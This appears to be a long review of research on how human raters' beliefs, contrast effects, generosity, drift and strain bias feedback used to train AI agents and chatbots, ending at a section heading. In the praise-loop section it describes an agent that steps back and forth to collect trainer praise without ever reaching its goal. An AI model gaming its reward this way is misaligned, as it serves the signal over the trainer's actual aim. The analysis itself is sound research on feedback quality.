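Suppose the inland road is worth 5, and the cliff road is worth 10 if the car arrives and −50 if it goes over the edge. Someone who thinks the car would go over once in 100 trips values the cliff road at 9.4 and prefers it. Someone who thinks it would go over once in five trips values it at −2 and prefers the inland road. They could watch the same video of a safe drive along the cliff and disagree about it, even though they assign the same value to each outcome.

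Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a formula in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare clips by the total reward in each. In a later model, Knox and colleagues assumed that people judge each move by its advantage for a perfect player. In Dandekar and Deshmukh's belief-based model, people judge each move by its advantage for the agent they imagine. The formula for comparisons keeps the same form, but the sum of these advantages over each clip replaces the total reward.

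On this view, people should take an agent's ability into account. Dandekar and colleagues tested this with simulated raters and agents that made random moves at a fixed rate. In three of four cases, training worked best when the raters assumed the correct rate. When agents moved randomly half the time, the average return was −7.4 when the raters assumed this rate and −8.5 when they assumed perfect play. The exception was the agent that moved randomly 10% of the time, which did better when the raters assumed perfect play.

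The researchers then tested whether real people's preferences depend on such beliefs. They recruited 259 people through the website Prolific and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched a simulated self-driving car obey the rules and overtake a slower car safely. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The control group saw no such video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one drive was faster and the other more cautious.

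People who had seen the reckless car preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe one (Cliff's delta = 0.31, p = 0.015 after correction). A random person from the reckless group had about a 66% chance of being more cautious than a random person from the safe group, counting ties as half (the probability of superiority). The equivalent figure was 77% to 80% in the Atari experiment, which compared people who had seen a weak agent with people who had seen a strong one.

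Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.23 for the reckless video and 0.85 for the safe one). But if the control group's true average lay halfway between the other two, a study of this size would have had only about a 15% chance of detecting its difference from either group.

The exclusions are a bigger concern. The researchers dropped people who failed to choose the better driving in two obvious pairs, or who weren't extremely confident about it. This left 146 people, and the researchers then randomly removed eight to make the groups equal, leaving 138. The main analysis also used only answers given with extreme confidence. All of this happened after people watched the videos, so the videos could have affected who stayed in the analysis and which of their answers counted. For example, if the crashes made some people less sure of themselves, the reckless group would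 have lost more of its hesitant members.

If the result is real, an ordinary contrast effect doesn't explain it. Watching a terrible driver might make both clips in a pair look better, but that would not change which one people prefer. Another possible explanation is that watching a crash makes people more careful about driving in general, whatever they believe about this car. Researchers could test this by showing people a crash involving a different car, driven by a human.

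### When people are wrong about the ground

People can also hold beliefs about the task itself. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, asked 211 people, nearly all from Arizona State University, to help an elf named Elfie plan a route to a cookie without falling into holes. Half saw maps covered in grass and half saw maps covered in ice. The researchers told some people, chosen at random, that the ground was stable and told others that it was slippery. Participants never saw Elfie walk, so they couldn't check what they had been told.

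Participants first rated how likely Elfie was to slip near an edge. They then gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two routes, dragging a planned route to correct it, and placing obstacles to make Elfie plan again. People who thought the ground was slippery favoured routes that kept away from the holes, and the researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback.

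The instructions changed people's danger ratings by 1.33 standard deviations on grass and 0.92 on ice. People who rated the danger higher also gave more cautious feedback. The researchers estimated that the change in danger ratings accounted for just over half of the instructions' effect on feedback on grass, and about a third on ice.

The remaining effect may exist because a single question measured beliefs imperfectly, or because some people took the instructions as a hint about what to do. The researchers randomised the instructions but not the beliefs, so the estimated shares are less certain than the overall effect.

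A detour is sensible on slippery ground, so these people weren't judging badly. But if the ground were in fact stable, a program that learned from their feedback could wrongly conclude that they prefer long routes.

### Telling the explanations apart

All three explanations allow earlier play to change feedback on later play, but they differ on when this should happen. The table shows what each predicts for a mediocre agent. "Shift" means the difference in feedback between people who first saw or heard about weak play and those who first saw or heard about strong play.

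| What researchers could do | Contrast | Teaching | Belief about ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that the agent has finished learning | Shift stays | Shift shrinks | Shift stays |
| Say that the two clips show unrelated agents | Shift stays | Shift shrinks | Shift shrinks |
| Describe earlier play without showing it | Shift probably shrinks | Shift stays | Shift stays |
| Ask people to choose between a bold and a cautious move | Little or no shift | Little or no shift | More caution after weak play |

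Beliefs about ability can also either raise or lower people's ratings. Someone who has seen an agent play superbly may treat its next mistake as bad luck and rate the agent higher. But someone who has learned from one agent how well such programs can play may expect more from the next agent and rate it lower. Only this second effect could help explain the Atari results.

The Atari experiment is close to the first two tests in the table. The workers rated recordings, so they had no learner to encourage, yet their ratings still shifted in all three games. This favours contrast over teaching. However, some workers may have thought the two clips showed the same agent before and after training, or rated out of habit as if they were teaching. The researchers could test this by repeating the experiment and telling workers that the agents are unrelated and have finished training.

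Ho and colleagues may already have data for another test, because each person in their first experiment saw 24 different dogs in random order. If the shift is a contrast effect, people should praise a correct step less when the previous dog also took a correct step, whereas if it is a way of teaching, the previous dog should make no difference, since each dog is a new pupil.

Rating a recorded clip is also a different task from training a learner. In the dog experiments, people responded to each step and thought the dog was learning. In several of the experiments, researchers promised them a bonus if the dog later performed well on its own. A person can think a step was only average and still give the dog a treat to change what it does next.

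The best evidence that people separate judging ability from giving feedback comes from the experiments with an improving dog. People's ratings of its ability stayed close to the truth while their praise for the same correct steps fell, so they weren't praising it less because they thought less of it. Researchers could do the same with game-playing agents by asking people after each clip how good the play was and what feedback the agent should get. If earlier play changed only the feedback, people would be teaching, but if it also changed their ratings of the play, teaching could not be the whole explanation.

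## Do people underrate or overrate agents overall?

Even if people adjust their feedback to suit a learner, they could still be too generous or too harsh on average. The evidence is mixed and depends on their role. Trainers give agents more praise than punishment, and people who guess an AI's test scores tend to guess too high. People who play alongside an AI can judge it harshly, but often because they dislike its style, not because they think it plays badly. None of these roles is quite the same as watching a recorded game and rating it.

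### More praise than punishment

In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, people taught an agent a simulated cooking task by rewarding and punishing it. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports that 69.8% of this feedback was positive. Even in the first quarter of the session, when the agent was usually at its worst, 16 of the 18 trainers gave more rewards than punishments.

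Knox and Stone found the same pattern in two other experiments, in which 27 people trained agents to play Tetris and 19 trained agents to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear even ten lines in a game, yet their trainers gave them more reward than punishment.

This may only look like overrating. A trainer who praises good moves and ignores bad ones gives only praise, even if they judge every move correctly. Even a poor player makes plenty of reasonable moves. The eight Tetris trainers are the most likely to have really overrated their agent, but they may have known it was hopeless and wanted to encourage it.

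### How praise can keep an agent from its goal

Generous praise can cause trouble even when every bit of it is deserved. Suppose an agent is one step from its goal. Stepping onto the goal earns 5 points of praise and ends the episode. If the agent steps back instead, the trainer says nothing, and when it steps forward again, the trainer gives it 1 point. By going back and forth forever, the agent can collect

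γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.7 this is worth 1.4 points, and at 0.9 it is worth 4.7, so the 5 points for finishing are the better deal. But at the usual 0.99, going back and forth is worth 49.7 points, and an agent that maximises praise will never finish.

This is the same kind of loop that Ho and colleagues found in people's feedback to virtual dogs. Knox and Stone call it a positive circuit. The trainer could break the loop by subtracting a point for each step back, but that means punishing about as much as praising, which few trainers do unprompted.

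Knox and Stone tested how much such loops hurt performance. They modeled the feedback of each of the 19 people who had trained the hill-climbing car, then let new agents learn from the models. All 19 agents performed as badly as possible when γ was 1, so that distant praise counted in full, and 18 did when γ was 0.99. The failing agents generally collected more predicted praise than the successful ones.

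Those trainers couldn't react to the new agents, so Knox and Stone also ran a live experiment. They analysed 42 crowdworkers who each trained an agent to cross a small maze, with γ set at random to one of five values between 0 and 1. Agents that counted only immediate praise reached the goal far more reliably than those that counted all future praise equally. At each value of γ, every agent that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any agent that reached it.

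The trainers' feedback also changed with γ. All ten gave mostly praise when γ was 0, but most gave more punishment than praise when it was 0.99 or 1, presumably because praise wasn't working. So how generous people are depends partly on how the agent learns.

One solution is to let the agent count the praise it will earn after it reaches the goal and starts again. If the start is ten steps away, each trip in the example earns 14 points, or 1.4 per step, versus 0.5 for going back and forth. When Knox and Stone set up the maze this way, agents generally did well at every γ below 1. The problem partly returned when the agents mostly updated their estimates for nearby squares, as many learning programs do.

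The loop shows that being equally generous to everything can do harm. An extra point for every complete game doesn't change how the games rank, but an extra point for every step favors long episodes over short ones. That is a problem in a maze, where a good agent finishes quickly. It matters less in Breakout, where a game usually ends because the agent missed the ball, so an agent has to play well to keep getting the extra points.

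### Do people expect too much of AI?

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 crowdworkers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they and a partner had each answered correctly. The researchers told some participants that the partner was an AI system and others that it was another person. For each topic, they chose AI models that were about as accurate as the human partners.

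A third of the participants never learned any true scores. On average, they rated an AI partner 3.0 points above themselves and a human partner only 0.8 points above. The other participants saw the partner's real score after every set, which reduced the difference. But by the last few sets, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people, and the less accurate ones about 0.2 points higher. Only about 34 people judged each kind of partner, so the smaller gap in particular could be due to chance.

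The participants overestimated the AI, but they never watched it answer a question, so they had to rely on its past scores and their general ideas about AI. The experiment also took place in January 2023, and today's best models would beat most people at trivia, so the same expectations would now be closer to the truth.

High expectations might make people harsher when they watch an agent. Someone who assumes computers are brilliant at video games may be disappointed by an agent that loses at Pong, and rate it lower than someone who expected little. Researchers could check this by asking people to predict an agent's score before they watch it. If people who predicted high scores gave low ratings, the same belief would be making them overestimate agents when predicting scores and underrate them after watching.

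### Do people notice when an agent gets worse?

People who help to train an agent may also assume that their help worked. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this with an agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for each step.

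Participants first played the game themselves, then watched the agent and marked the moves they would have made differently. From six already trained agents, the program switched to a similar one that best matched these corrections. Most participants then saw the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. They did this five times, and the researchers warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

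The researchers recruited 308 people through Prolific and analysed 280. One group saw both versions on the board where they had given their corrections, another saw them on a board chosen to maximise the difference in score, and a third saw them on a random board. A control group saw no comparison and had to accept every update. A choice counted as correct if the version the participant kept had the higher average score over 18 boards.

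When the update had made the agent worse, people who saw the same board chose correctly 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for people who saw the board with the largest difference. Solomon and colleagues conclude that people tend to assume an update is an improvement unless they see clear evidence that it isn't.

That may be true, but the 42.0% doesn't prove it, because some of the clips were misleading. In the control group, 74% of updates improved the agent on the board where people had given corrections, but only 65% improved it on average. So at least a quarter of the updates that didn't help on average did help on that board. Someone who saw only that board and chose the new version would have judged the clips correctly but been marked wrong. To isolate optimism, researchers could show the two versions without revealing which is new. If people then rejected more of the bad updates,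 the word "updated" must have been swaying them.

At the end, participants compared the agent's skill with their own on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), where 4 meant the same. The average was 3.64 in the group that saw the largest differences, 3.13 in the same-board group and 3.09 in the control group. On average, people therefore thought the agent was somewhat worse than they were, even though many had accepted updates that harmed it. These judgements are compatible because someone can think the agent has improved and still think it is worse than they are.

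These low ratings aren't good evidence of underrating either. The researchers designed the task so that people could easily spot the agent's mistakes, so they expected participants to feel superior. The participants may have been better players than the agent. Comparing each person's practice scores with the agent's on the same boards would show whether they were.

### Disliking a partner that scores well

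The best-known evidence that people rate agents harshly comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players build piles of cards in order. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can share information only through a limited number of hints. The team's score runs from 0 to 25.

Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), had 29 people play three games with each of two agents, without telling them which was which. One agent followed hand-written rules, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning with a method meant to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based one. They trusted it more, understood it better and called it the better Hanabi player.

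Some players held this view despite their own results. Three people reached 24 points in a game with the learned agent. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with the learned agent, and only 28, 48 and 35 with the rule-based agent. All three still gave the rule-based agent the strongest possible preference. One participant called the rule-based agent "dumb but workable", according to an account by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where several of the researchers worked. This person thought the learned agent knew the rules but did not play like a teammate.

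The players' views of the agents' skill are less clear than their preferences. After each game, they rated the statement "The agent is playing poorly", and these ratings did not differ significantly between the agents. The difference appeared only when players compared the two directly at the end. With 29 people, it is hard to tell whether frustration influenced their final answer about skill or the direct comparison was better at detecting a small difference.

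It is also unclear whether the players were wrong. The team shares one score, so a person can make up for a bad partner's play. The learned agent scored about 24 with a copy of itself, but only about 16 with people in an earlier, smaller test. If it ignored hints that any human would understand, it was a poor partner for humans.

A larger study weakens the idea that people dislike learned agents in general. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people each play with two of eight agents (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*). This time, the same rule-based agent and a version of the same learned agent got similar ratings for teamwork, and some other learned agents were among the highest rated. The correlation between game scores and teamwork ratings was only 0.20 when an agent that moved at random was excluded.

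Obvious mistakes seem to matter more. Players could press a button whenever a partner's move looked questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent's information was enough to show that the card was unplayable. Such moves made up only about 1% of turns in games between agents. A spectator might likewise remember the one easy ball a Pong agent missed and forget the fifty it returned, which would make the agent seem worse than its score.

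### Liking and competence can come apart

*Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows the clearest separation between liking and judged skill. In the study's game, a person and an agent teamed up to catch moving targets worth different numbers of points. The researchers built five agents and analysed data from 287 people, each of whom played with two of the agents, once with few targets on the screen and once with many.

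One agent ignored the person and went for the best targets, even those the person was already chasing. It scored more points than any other agent, and when there were few targets, its teams also had the highest scores by a narrow margin. But people chose it over the alternative only 20% of the time when there were few targets and 23% when there were many.

People didn't necessarily think the selfish agent was bad at the game. When there were few targets, they rated it as competent as two other agents, each of which they chose about half of the time. When there were many targets, they rated the selfish agent as more competent than an agent that went for the least valuable targets, yet 71% of those who had played with both preferred the latter.

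Mayer and colleagues found that people tended to choose agents whose scores were close to their own and, when targets were few, agents that took fewer of the targets the person was chasing. Neither the agent's score nor its rated competence clearly influenced the choice. A training program that learned from these choices would favour agents that leave the good targets to people. That could be what someone wants from a teammate, but it would be a mistake to treat the choices as measurements of skill.

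The Atari raters had no such stake in the game, so annoyance at agents that steal their targets or waste their hints should play little part in their ratings. But labels like "terrible" and "excellent" could refer to skill, style or entertainment. A rater could give a low rating to an agent that wins by a dull trick, even while knowing that it is winning.

### Would an equally good human get a higher rating?

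*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies in which people dealt with either an agent or a human who performed equally well. On average, people rated the agents 0.46 standard deviations less competent than the humans (23 studies) and 0.35 less likeable (28 studies). The likeability gap was larger in games, at 0.83, but that figure comes from only four studies. Reported trust did not differ significantly.

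These results may be compatible with the trivia experiment, in which people put AI above equally accurate humans, because participants judged different things. A person who thinks competence includes understanding what one is doing can expect a machine to get more answers right and still call it less competent.

The gap in competence also depended on the agent's appearance. It was 0.67 standard deviations for robots and other physical agents but 0.23 for agents on a screen. It was 0.61 when the agent and the human looked different, but only 0.17 when they looked the same, which was not significantly different from zero. The studies being compared also differed in other ways, so appearance may not be the whole explanation.

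A Pong paddle looks the same whoever controls it, so the smallest of these figures is probably the best guide to ratings of game recordings. An effect of that size would lower a rating by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale if the standard deviation were 0.8, much less than the half-point shift from seeing a better or worse agent first. Even this estimate may not apply well to recordings, because Zhou and colleagues included only studies in which people took part in an interaction or imagined doing so, not those in which they only watched.

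Whether people underrate or overrate agents probably depends more on the game than on any general attitude to machines. If half of the top score deserves a rating of 3, the Atari raters were at first a little harsh in Pong and very generous in Breakout.

A study could directly measure any prejudice against machines by telling a random half of the raters that a person was playing. But it would need about 540 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.17 standard deviations.

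## What happens over many ratings and many months?

Each participant in the Atari experiment rated just two clips, but someone who trains an agent may watch hundreds. Suppose a rater sees a superb agent on Monday. If the contrast effect is brief, the rater will give the next clip a lower rating and the one after that a normal rating. But if the superb agent changes what the rater expects of all agents, the rater will still give clips lower ratings on Friday.

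Ramesh and colleagues suggest that contrast may help explain why trainers' feedback changes over long sessions. They note that experience may weaken the effect and call for studies of longer interactions. The best long-run evidence so far comes from people who judge chatbots rather than game-playing agents. These judges' standards seem to have risen over fifteen months, but seeing a strong chatbot did not make their next vote harsher.

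### Fifteen months of votes on unchanged chatbots

On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a question and the site picks two anonymous chatbots to answer it. The visitor votes for one of the answers, calls a tie or clicks "both are bad", and only then learns which chatbots wrote them.

Chen and colleagues analysed votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only chatbots with fixed versions, such as dated releases that companies say don't change. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of chatbots. They compared each pair only with itself at other times, so improvements in newer chatbots could not affect the result.

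The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

People's choices between the two answers changed much less. In 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes, the stronger chatbot's share of the votes that picked a winner had no trend (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). That share had fallen by as much as 9 points during 2023, but this figure comes from relatively few votes on a small set of early chatbots.

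Meanwhile, the chatbots on the website improved a lot. An average one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet visitors rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% of the time in August 2024, so someone judging by this share alone would have seen no progress.

### Higher standards or harder questions?

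Chen and colleagues describe each vote with a simple model. A voter sees two answers of quality q₁ and q₂ and has a threshold r, the lowest quality they will accept. They click "both are bad" if

max(q₁, q₂) < r

and otherwise prefer the better answer. If the answers are worth 5 and 6, a voter with a threshold of 4 picks the second one, and a voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both. The two voters may still agree about which answer is better.

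Rejections can increase because r has risen or because q has fallen. Since q is quality as the voter perceives it, it falls if people get better at spotting mistakes. Chen and colleagues count both a higher threshold and closer scrutiny as becoming pickier, and they can't separate the two with their data. But q would also fall if people asked harder questions, if a company changed how it ran a chatbot (such as by giving it new hidden instructions), or if a website redesign made answers look worse. Rejections could also increase because different people are voting. The table shows how much of the increase remained when the researchers checked each explanation.

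| Possible cause | What the researchers did | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|---|
| | Used all votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Harder questions | Adjusted for language, subject, difficulty and length | 1.57 |
| Harder questions | Used only easy, single questions in English | 1.30 |
| Changes in how companies ran the chatbots | Used only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
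| Changes in how companies ran the chatbots | Used only chatbots whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the website | Compared only votes cast between the same two changes to the page | 1.03 |
| Different voters | Compared each voter with themselves over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Different voters | Compared the same voter on the same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |

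Harder questions are the most difficult explanation to rule out. The public data don't include the questions, only labels such as the language and whether a question needs expert knowledge, and two questions with the same labels can differ a lot in difficulty. The measured features of the questions and conversations explain only about 2% of the variation in votes. The researchers calculated that hidden differences could account for the whole rise if the measured and hidden features together explained 23%, assuming that the hidden features mattered as much as the measured ones. Since 23% would be high for individual yes-or-no verdicts, harder questions probably explain at most part of the rise.

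The comparisons within voters are also inexact, because the data identify voters by a code based on their network address, and one "voter" may be a household or an office. Still, a change in who voted is unlikely to explain the whole rise, since the same addresses also became harsher.

Newcomers also became harsher. With each passing month, a new voter's first vote was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". These people may have picked up their standards from other chatbots before they visited the website. But Chen and colleagues didn't record what else people had used, and chatbot quality rose almost in a straight line with time, so their data can't separate the effect of better chatbots from that of something else that grew over the same months.

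Even if they did, the later voters weren't necessarily wrong. A person who has started to use chatbots for serious work may need better answers than before, and a rejection accurately reflects that need. It would be a mistake to treat the rejection as evidence that the chatbot has got worse.

### Does a strong chatbot make the next vote harsher?

Standards could rise slowly over many months even if no single encounter made much difference. Chen and colleagues tested for an immediate contrast effect by looking at the stronger of the two chatbots in each person's previous vote. The website had chosen that chatbot, so voters in a demanding mood could not have picked a stronger one.

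The researchers measured strength on the chess rating scale, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%. For every 100 points of extra strength in the previous vote, the chance of a "both are bad" vote fell by 0.11 percentage points (standard error 0.09), whereas a contrast effect would have raised it. When they compared each voter only with themselves, the chance fell by 0.25 points (standard error 0.09). So people were, if anything, slightly kinder after seeing a strong chatbot.

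This result draws on 916,214 votes, so it is much more precise than the Atari experiment's. Even at the top of the 95% confidence range for the first estimate, a previous chatbot 400 points stronger would add less than 0.3 percentage points. In the Atari experiment, a better agent lowered the next rating by at least half a standard deviation. If opinions of chatbots' answers follow a bell curve and 17% fall below the threshold, lowering all of them by half a standard deviation would raise that share to about 32%, which would be easy to detect with this many votes.

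But people may choose their next question in a way that hides some of the contrast effect. Someone who gets two bad answers might ask the same difficult question again and get two more. This would add "both are bad" votes after weak chatbots, whereas contrast would add them after strong ones.

New leading chatbots didn't consistently make voters harsher either. The share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o appeared on the website in May 2024, but it had fallen by 1.3 points when GPT-4 Turbo appeared a month earlier.

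### Why did the Atari raters react differently?

The chatbot votes don't show that the Atari result was wrong, because reading an answer to one's own question is very different from watching a paddle hit a ball. Several differences between the studies could explain why a contrast effect appeared in only one of them, and each leads to a testable prediction.

| Difference | What to expect if this is the reason |
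|---|---|
| Chatbot voters usually ask a new question, which makes the last answers harder to compare with the new ones | Contrast appears when people judge several answers to one question, and shrinks when game raters watch a different game first |
| Chatbot voters see two answers side by side, so they always have something else to compare with | Contrast appears when people judge one answer at a time, and shrinks when game raters watch two clips together |
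| A "both are bad" vote is coarse, and changes only when an opinion crosses the threshold | Contrast appears when people rate each answer from 1 to 5 |
| The chatbot test includes only people who voted again | The strength of the chatbots that people have just seen affects who comes back |
| The Atari workers watched one game twice, and the first clip was all they had to go on | Contrast fades as people rate more clips, and affects a chatbot voter's second vote more than their fiftieth |

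The coarse verdict can't be the whole reason, because a shift as large as the Atari one would still have shown up in the votes. The last explanation fits adaptation-level theory, in which one more experience hardly changes an average of many. This explanation is also fairly easy to check, because the public data include a code for each voter and the time of each vote. But people may have used chatbots elsewhere for months before their first vote on the website, so even their second vote may come too late to show much contrast.

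A smaller study gives weak evidence about two of the other explanations. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in their own fields. The researchers rated each idea separately from 0 to 10, so they did not choose between ideas side by side or give a coarse verdict. A human had written one of the ideas, and its rating did not depend significantly on the quality of the ideas before it. However, a study with 63 people could easily miss a moderate effect, and the ideas probably differed much less in quality than a beginner and an expert at Pong.

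For games, the simplest test would be to show people twenty clips in random order instead of two. If the previous clip affected people's ratings as much at the end as at the start, contrast would be a lasting problem for anyone who collects them.

### Do standards always rise?

Other judges have become more generous with experience. In *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, O'Connor and Cheema (2018) found that scores on a televised dance competition rose across 20 seasons, and that university professors gave higher grades when they taught the same course again. The dancers and students may have improved, but ratings also rose in an experiment where people rated short stories over two weeks. The stories came in random order, so the later ones were no better on average.

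The University of Virginia's *From Amazon to 'Dancing with the Stars,' Judges' Ratings Rise Over Time* gives the researchers' explanation that ratings rise because judging feels easier with practice, and people mistake that ease for quality in whatever they are judging. In 5,511 dance scores from three judges, each judge's average rose even after the researchers allowed for the experience and quality of the professional dancers.

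Chatbots improved far more quickly than short stories do, which may be why the people judging chatbots became harsher instead. Both effects could apply to people who train a game-playing agent. Their expectations may rise as the agent improves, but rating it also gets easier, which may make them more generous. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

Zhang and colleagues' study shows how hard it can be to detect a slow change. Each researcher rated the same human-written idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rose by 0.44 points out of 10, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time (p = 0.121). Individual ratings were much less stable than the average. Agreement between a person's two ratings was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect, and a rating could change by up to 4.4 points without indicating a real change of opinion. The evidence for a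 general trend is therefore weaker than the title's claim that judgement "drifts", and much of the movement could be random error.

The evidence closest to game play has a similar problem. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used feedback from 50 people who had watched agents learn three games, including bowling and hide-and-seek, for five or ten minutes each. Ji and Chen suggest that people first reward an agent for trying things out and later expect it to pursue the goal. To support this, they plotted short stretches of play, with similar ones close together, and coloured each by its feedback. Similar play often got very different feedback.

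But the plot doesn't show when people gave the feedback, so steadily rising standards and erratic button-pressing could look the same. The program used to match similar stretches of play may also have missed details that mattered to the raters. Plotting feedback on similar play against time would test more directly whether standards rose.

### When the raters change

Over many months, a project may also change its raters. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video. Three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026, using a checklist that covered problems such as delays, interruptions and frozen video. The date of the interview explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while the date and the reviewer's identity together explained 16.2%.

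Two reviewers who scored recordings from the same dates differed by 0.79 standard deviations on average. Such a difference can hide an agent's improvement when the mix of reviewers changes. Suppose one reviewer gives an agent 80 points and another gives the same work 70. In April, the first reviewer scores everything, so the average is 80. The agent then improves by 5 points, and the second reviewer starts scoring half of the recordings. The reviewers now give 85 and 75, so the average is still 80.

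Something similar happened in the study. The stricter of the two reviewers joined in May, and the raw scores showed almost no trend (0.002 standard deviations a month). After adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found an improvement of 0.102 standard deviations a month.

The gap between the two reviewers varied by question, so subtracting a fixed number of points from the lenient reviewer's scores would not have removed it. The stricter reviewer was much harsher about delays, where someone has to decide how long is too long, but the two nearly agreed about whether the video froze. The stricter reviewer also reported fewer critical failures, 2.0% against 5.0%. This suggests that raters of game play may agree about who won a point but still disagree widely about whether the play was "good".

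In the study, "drift" refers to changes in the agent. Zhang and Esposito measured stable differences between reviewers but assumed that the reviewers' shared standards stayed the same. The agent improved more than the study estimates if both reviewers became stricter over the five months, as the chatbot voters did, and less if they became kinder, as the dance judges did.

The Atari experiment largely avoided this problem by assigning people to groups at random, which tends to spread strict and lenient raters evenly. A small team that trains one agent doesn't have this protection. If a strict rater replaces a lenient one halfway through, the agent may suddenly get less praise for the same play.

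### When a rater has a bad day

The same person may also judge differently when tired or distressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that this could affect how chatbots are trained. Some raters have to read violent or upsetting material for long periods. The researchers suggest that the strain could make them prefer answers that offer immediate comfort over answers that move on to practical advice.

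They use invented numbers to show how this could affect the training data. Suppose raters make 20% of their choices under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The overall preference then shifts by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points, so an even split becomes 53 to 47. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not reduce the shift, because they would share the same bias.

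Shared working conditions could also make a large group of raters less informative than it looks. If raters work in groups of n, and ρ measures how alike the judgements within a group are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by

1 + (n − 1)ρ.

With groups of 200 and a ρ of 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 gives only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

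All of this is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure any rater's state or judgements, and nobody has measured ρ for people who do this work. The pilot study they plan would examine chatbots' answers, so it could not show that strain had affected the raters. Their most direct prediction is that raters' preference for comforting answers grows with the time they have spent on upsetting material. Testing it would require companies' private records.

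Watching Pong could easily bore raters, though it is unlikely to distress them. A bored rater might give everything a 3, or become impatient and give everything a 2. Unlike contrast, the effect of boredom should depend on how long the person has been working rather than on which agent they saw last. If the clips come in random order, researchers can estimate the two effects separately.

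## How much would biased ratings harm training?

Biased ratings matter for training only if agents learn worse behaviour from them. Ramesh and colleagues studied this with simulated trainers that grow stricter as an agent improves. They report that these trainers reduced agents' performance by up to 98%.

That figure is accurate for one game, but it is a poor guide to how much human raters would harm training. The simulated trainers differed from the people in the experiment in several ways and were probably much harsher. The damage also depended on how the learning program handled small or changing rewards.

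### A trainer that gets stricter

A simulated trainer is a program that takes the game's own reward and changes it before the agent receives it. Ramesh and colleagues used the rule

simulated reward = L(C) × game reward.

C is the agent's best score in any game since training began. L is the damping, a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 1 and falls as C rises. The same achievement therefore earns less once the trainer has seen the agent do better.

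The researchers tried two kinds of damping, in which rewards shrink either linearly or exponentially as the agent's best score rises. They don't give the exact functions, but suppose the highest possible score is 100 and the agent's best score is C. Linear damping might multiply each reward by 1 − C/100, and exponential damping by e^(−C/20). At a best score of 20, the linear trainer would give 80% of each reward and the exponential one 37%. At a best score of 80, they would give 20% and 2%. The exponential version has some basis in earlier work, since Isbell and Shelton found that people's rewards to a chat-room program fell exponentially as it improved.

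Some trainers updated the damping after every new record, some every 2 million steps, and some only once, halfway through training. The agents learned by advantage actor-critic (A2C), as did the agents in the videos. They trained for 10 million steps on Pong, Breakout, Beam Rider or Space Invaders, in which the player shoots at rows of descending aliens. The table gives each agent's average game score, without damping, over the last million steps.

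| Damping and when it changed | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damping | 15.4 | 24.2 | 83.1 | 489.4 |
| Linear, once halfway | 16.0 | 40.9 | 99.8 | 988.5 |
| Exponential, once halfway | 4.1 | 0.4 | 57.2 | 121.9 |
| Linear, every 2 million steps | 6.9 | 9.3 | 104.1 | 1,107.0 |
| Exponential, every 2 million steps | 3.8 | 0.4 | 74.8 | 140.4 |
| Linear, every record | −20.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 527.5 |
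| Exponential, every record | −6.8 | 0.3 | 43.8 | 239.7 |

Pong needed an extra rule because its rewards can be negative. The trainer punished lost points lightly at first, then punished them more heavily and rewarded won points less as the agent improved.

### Where does the 98% come from?

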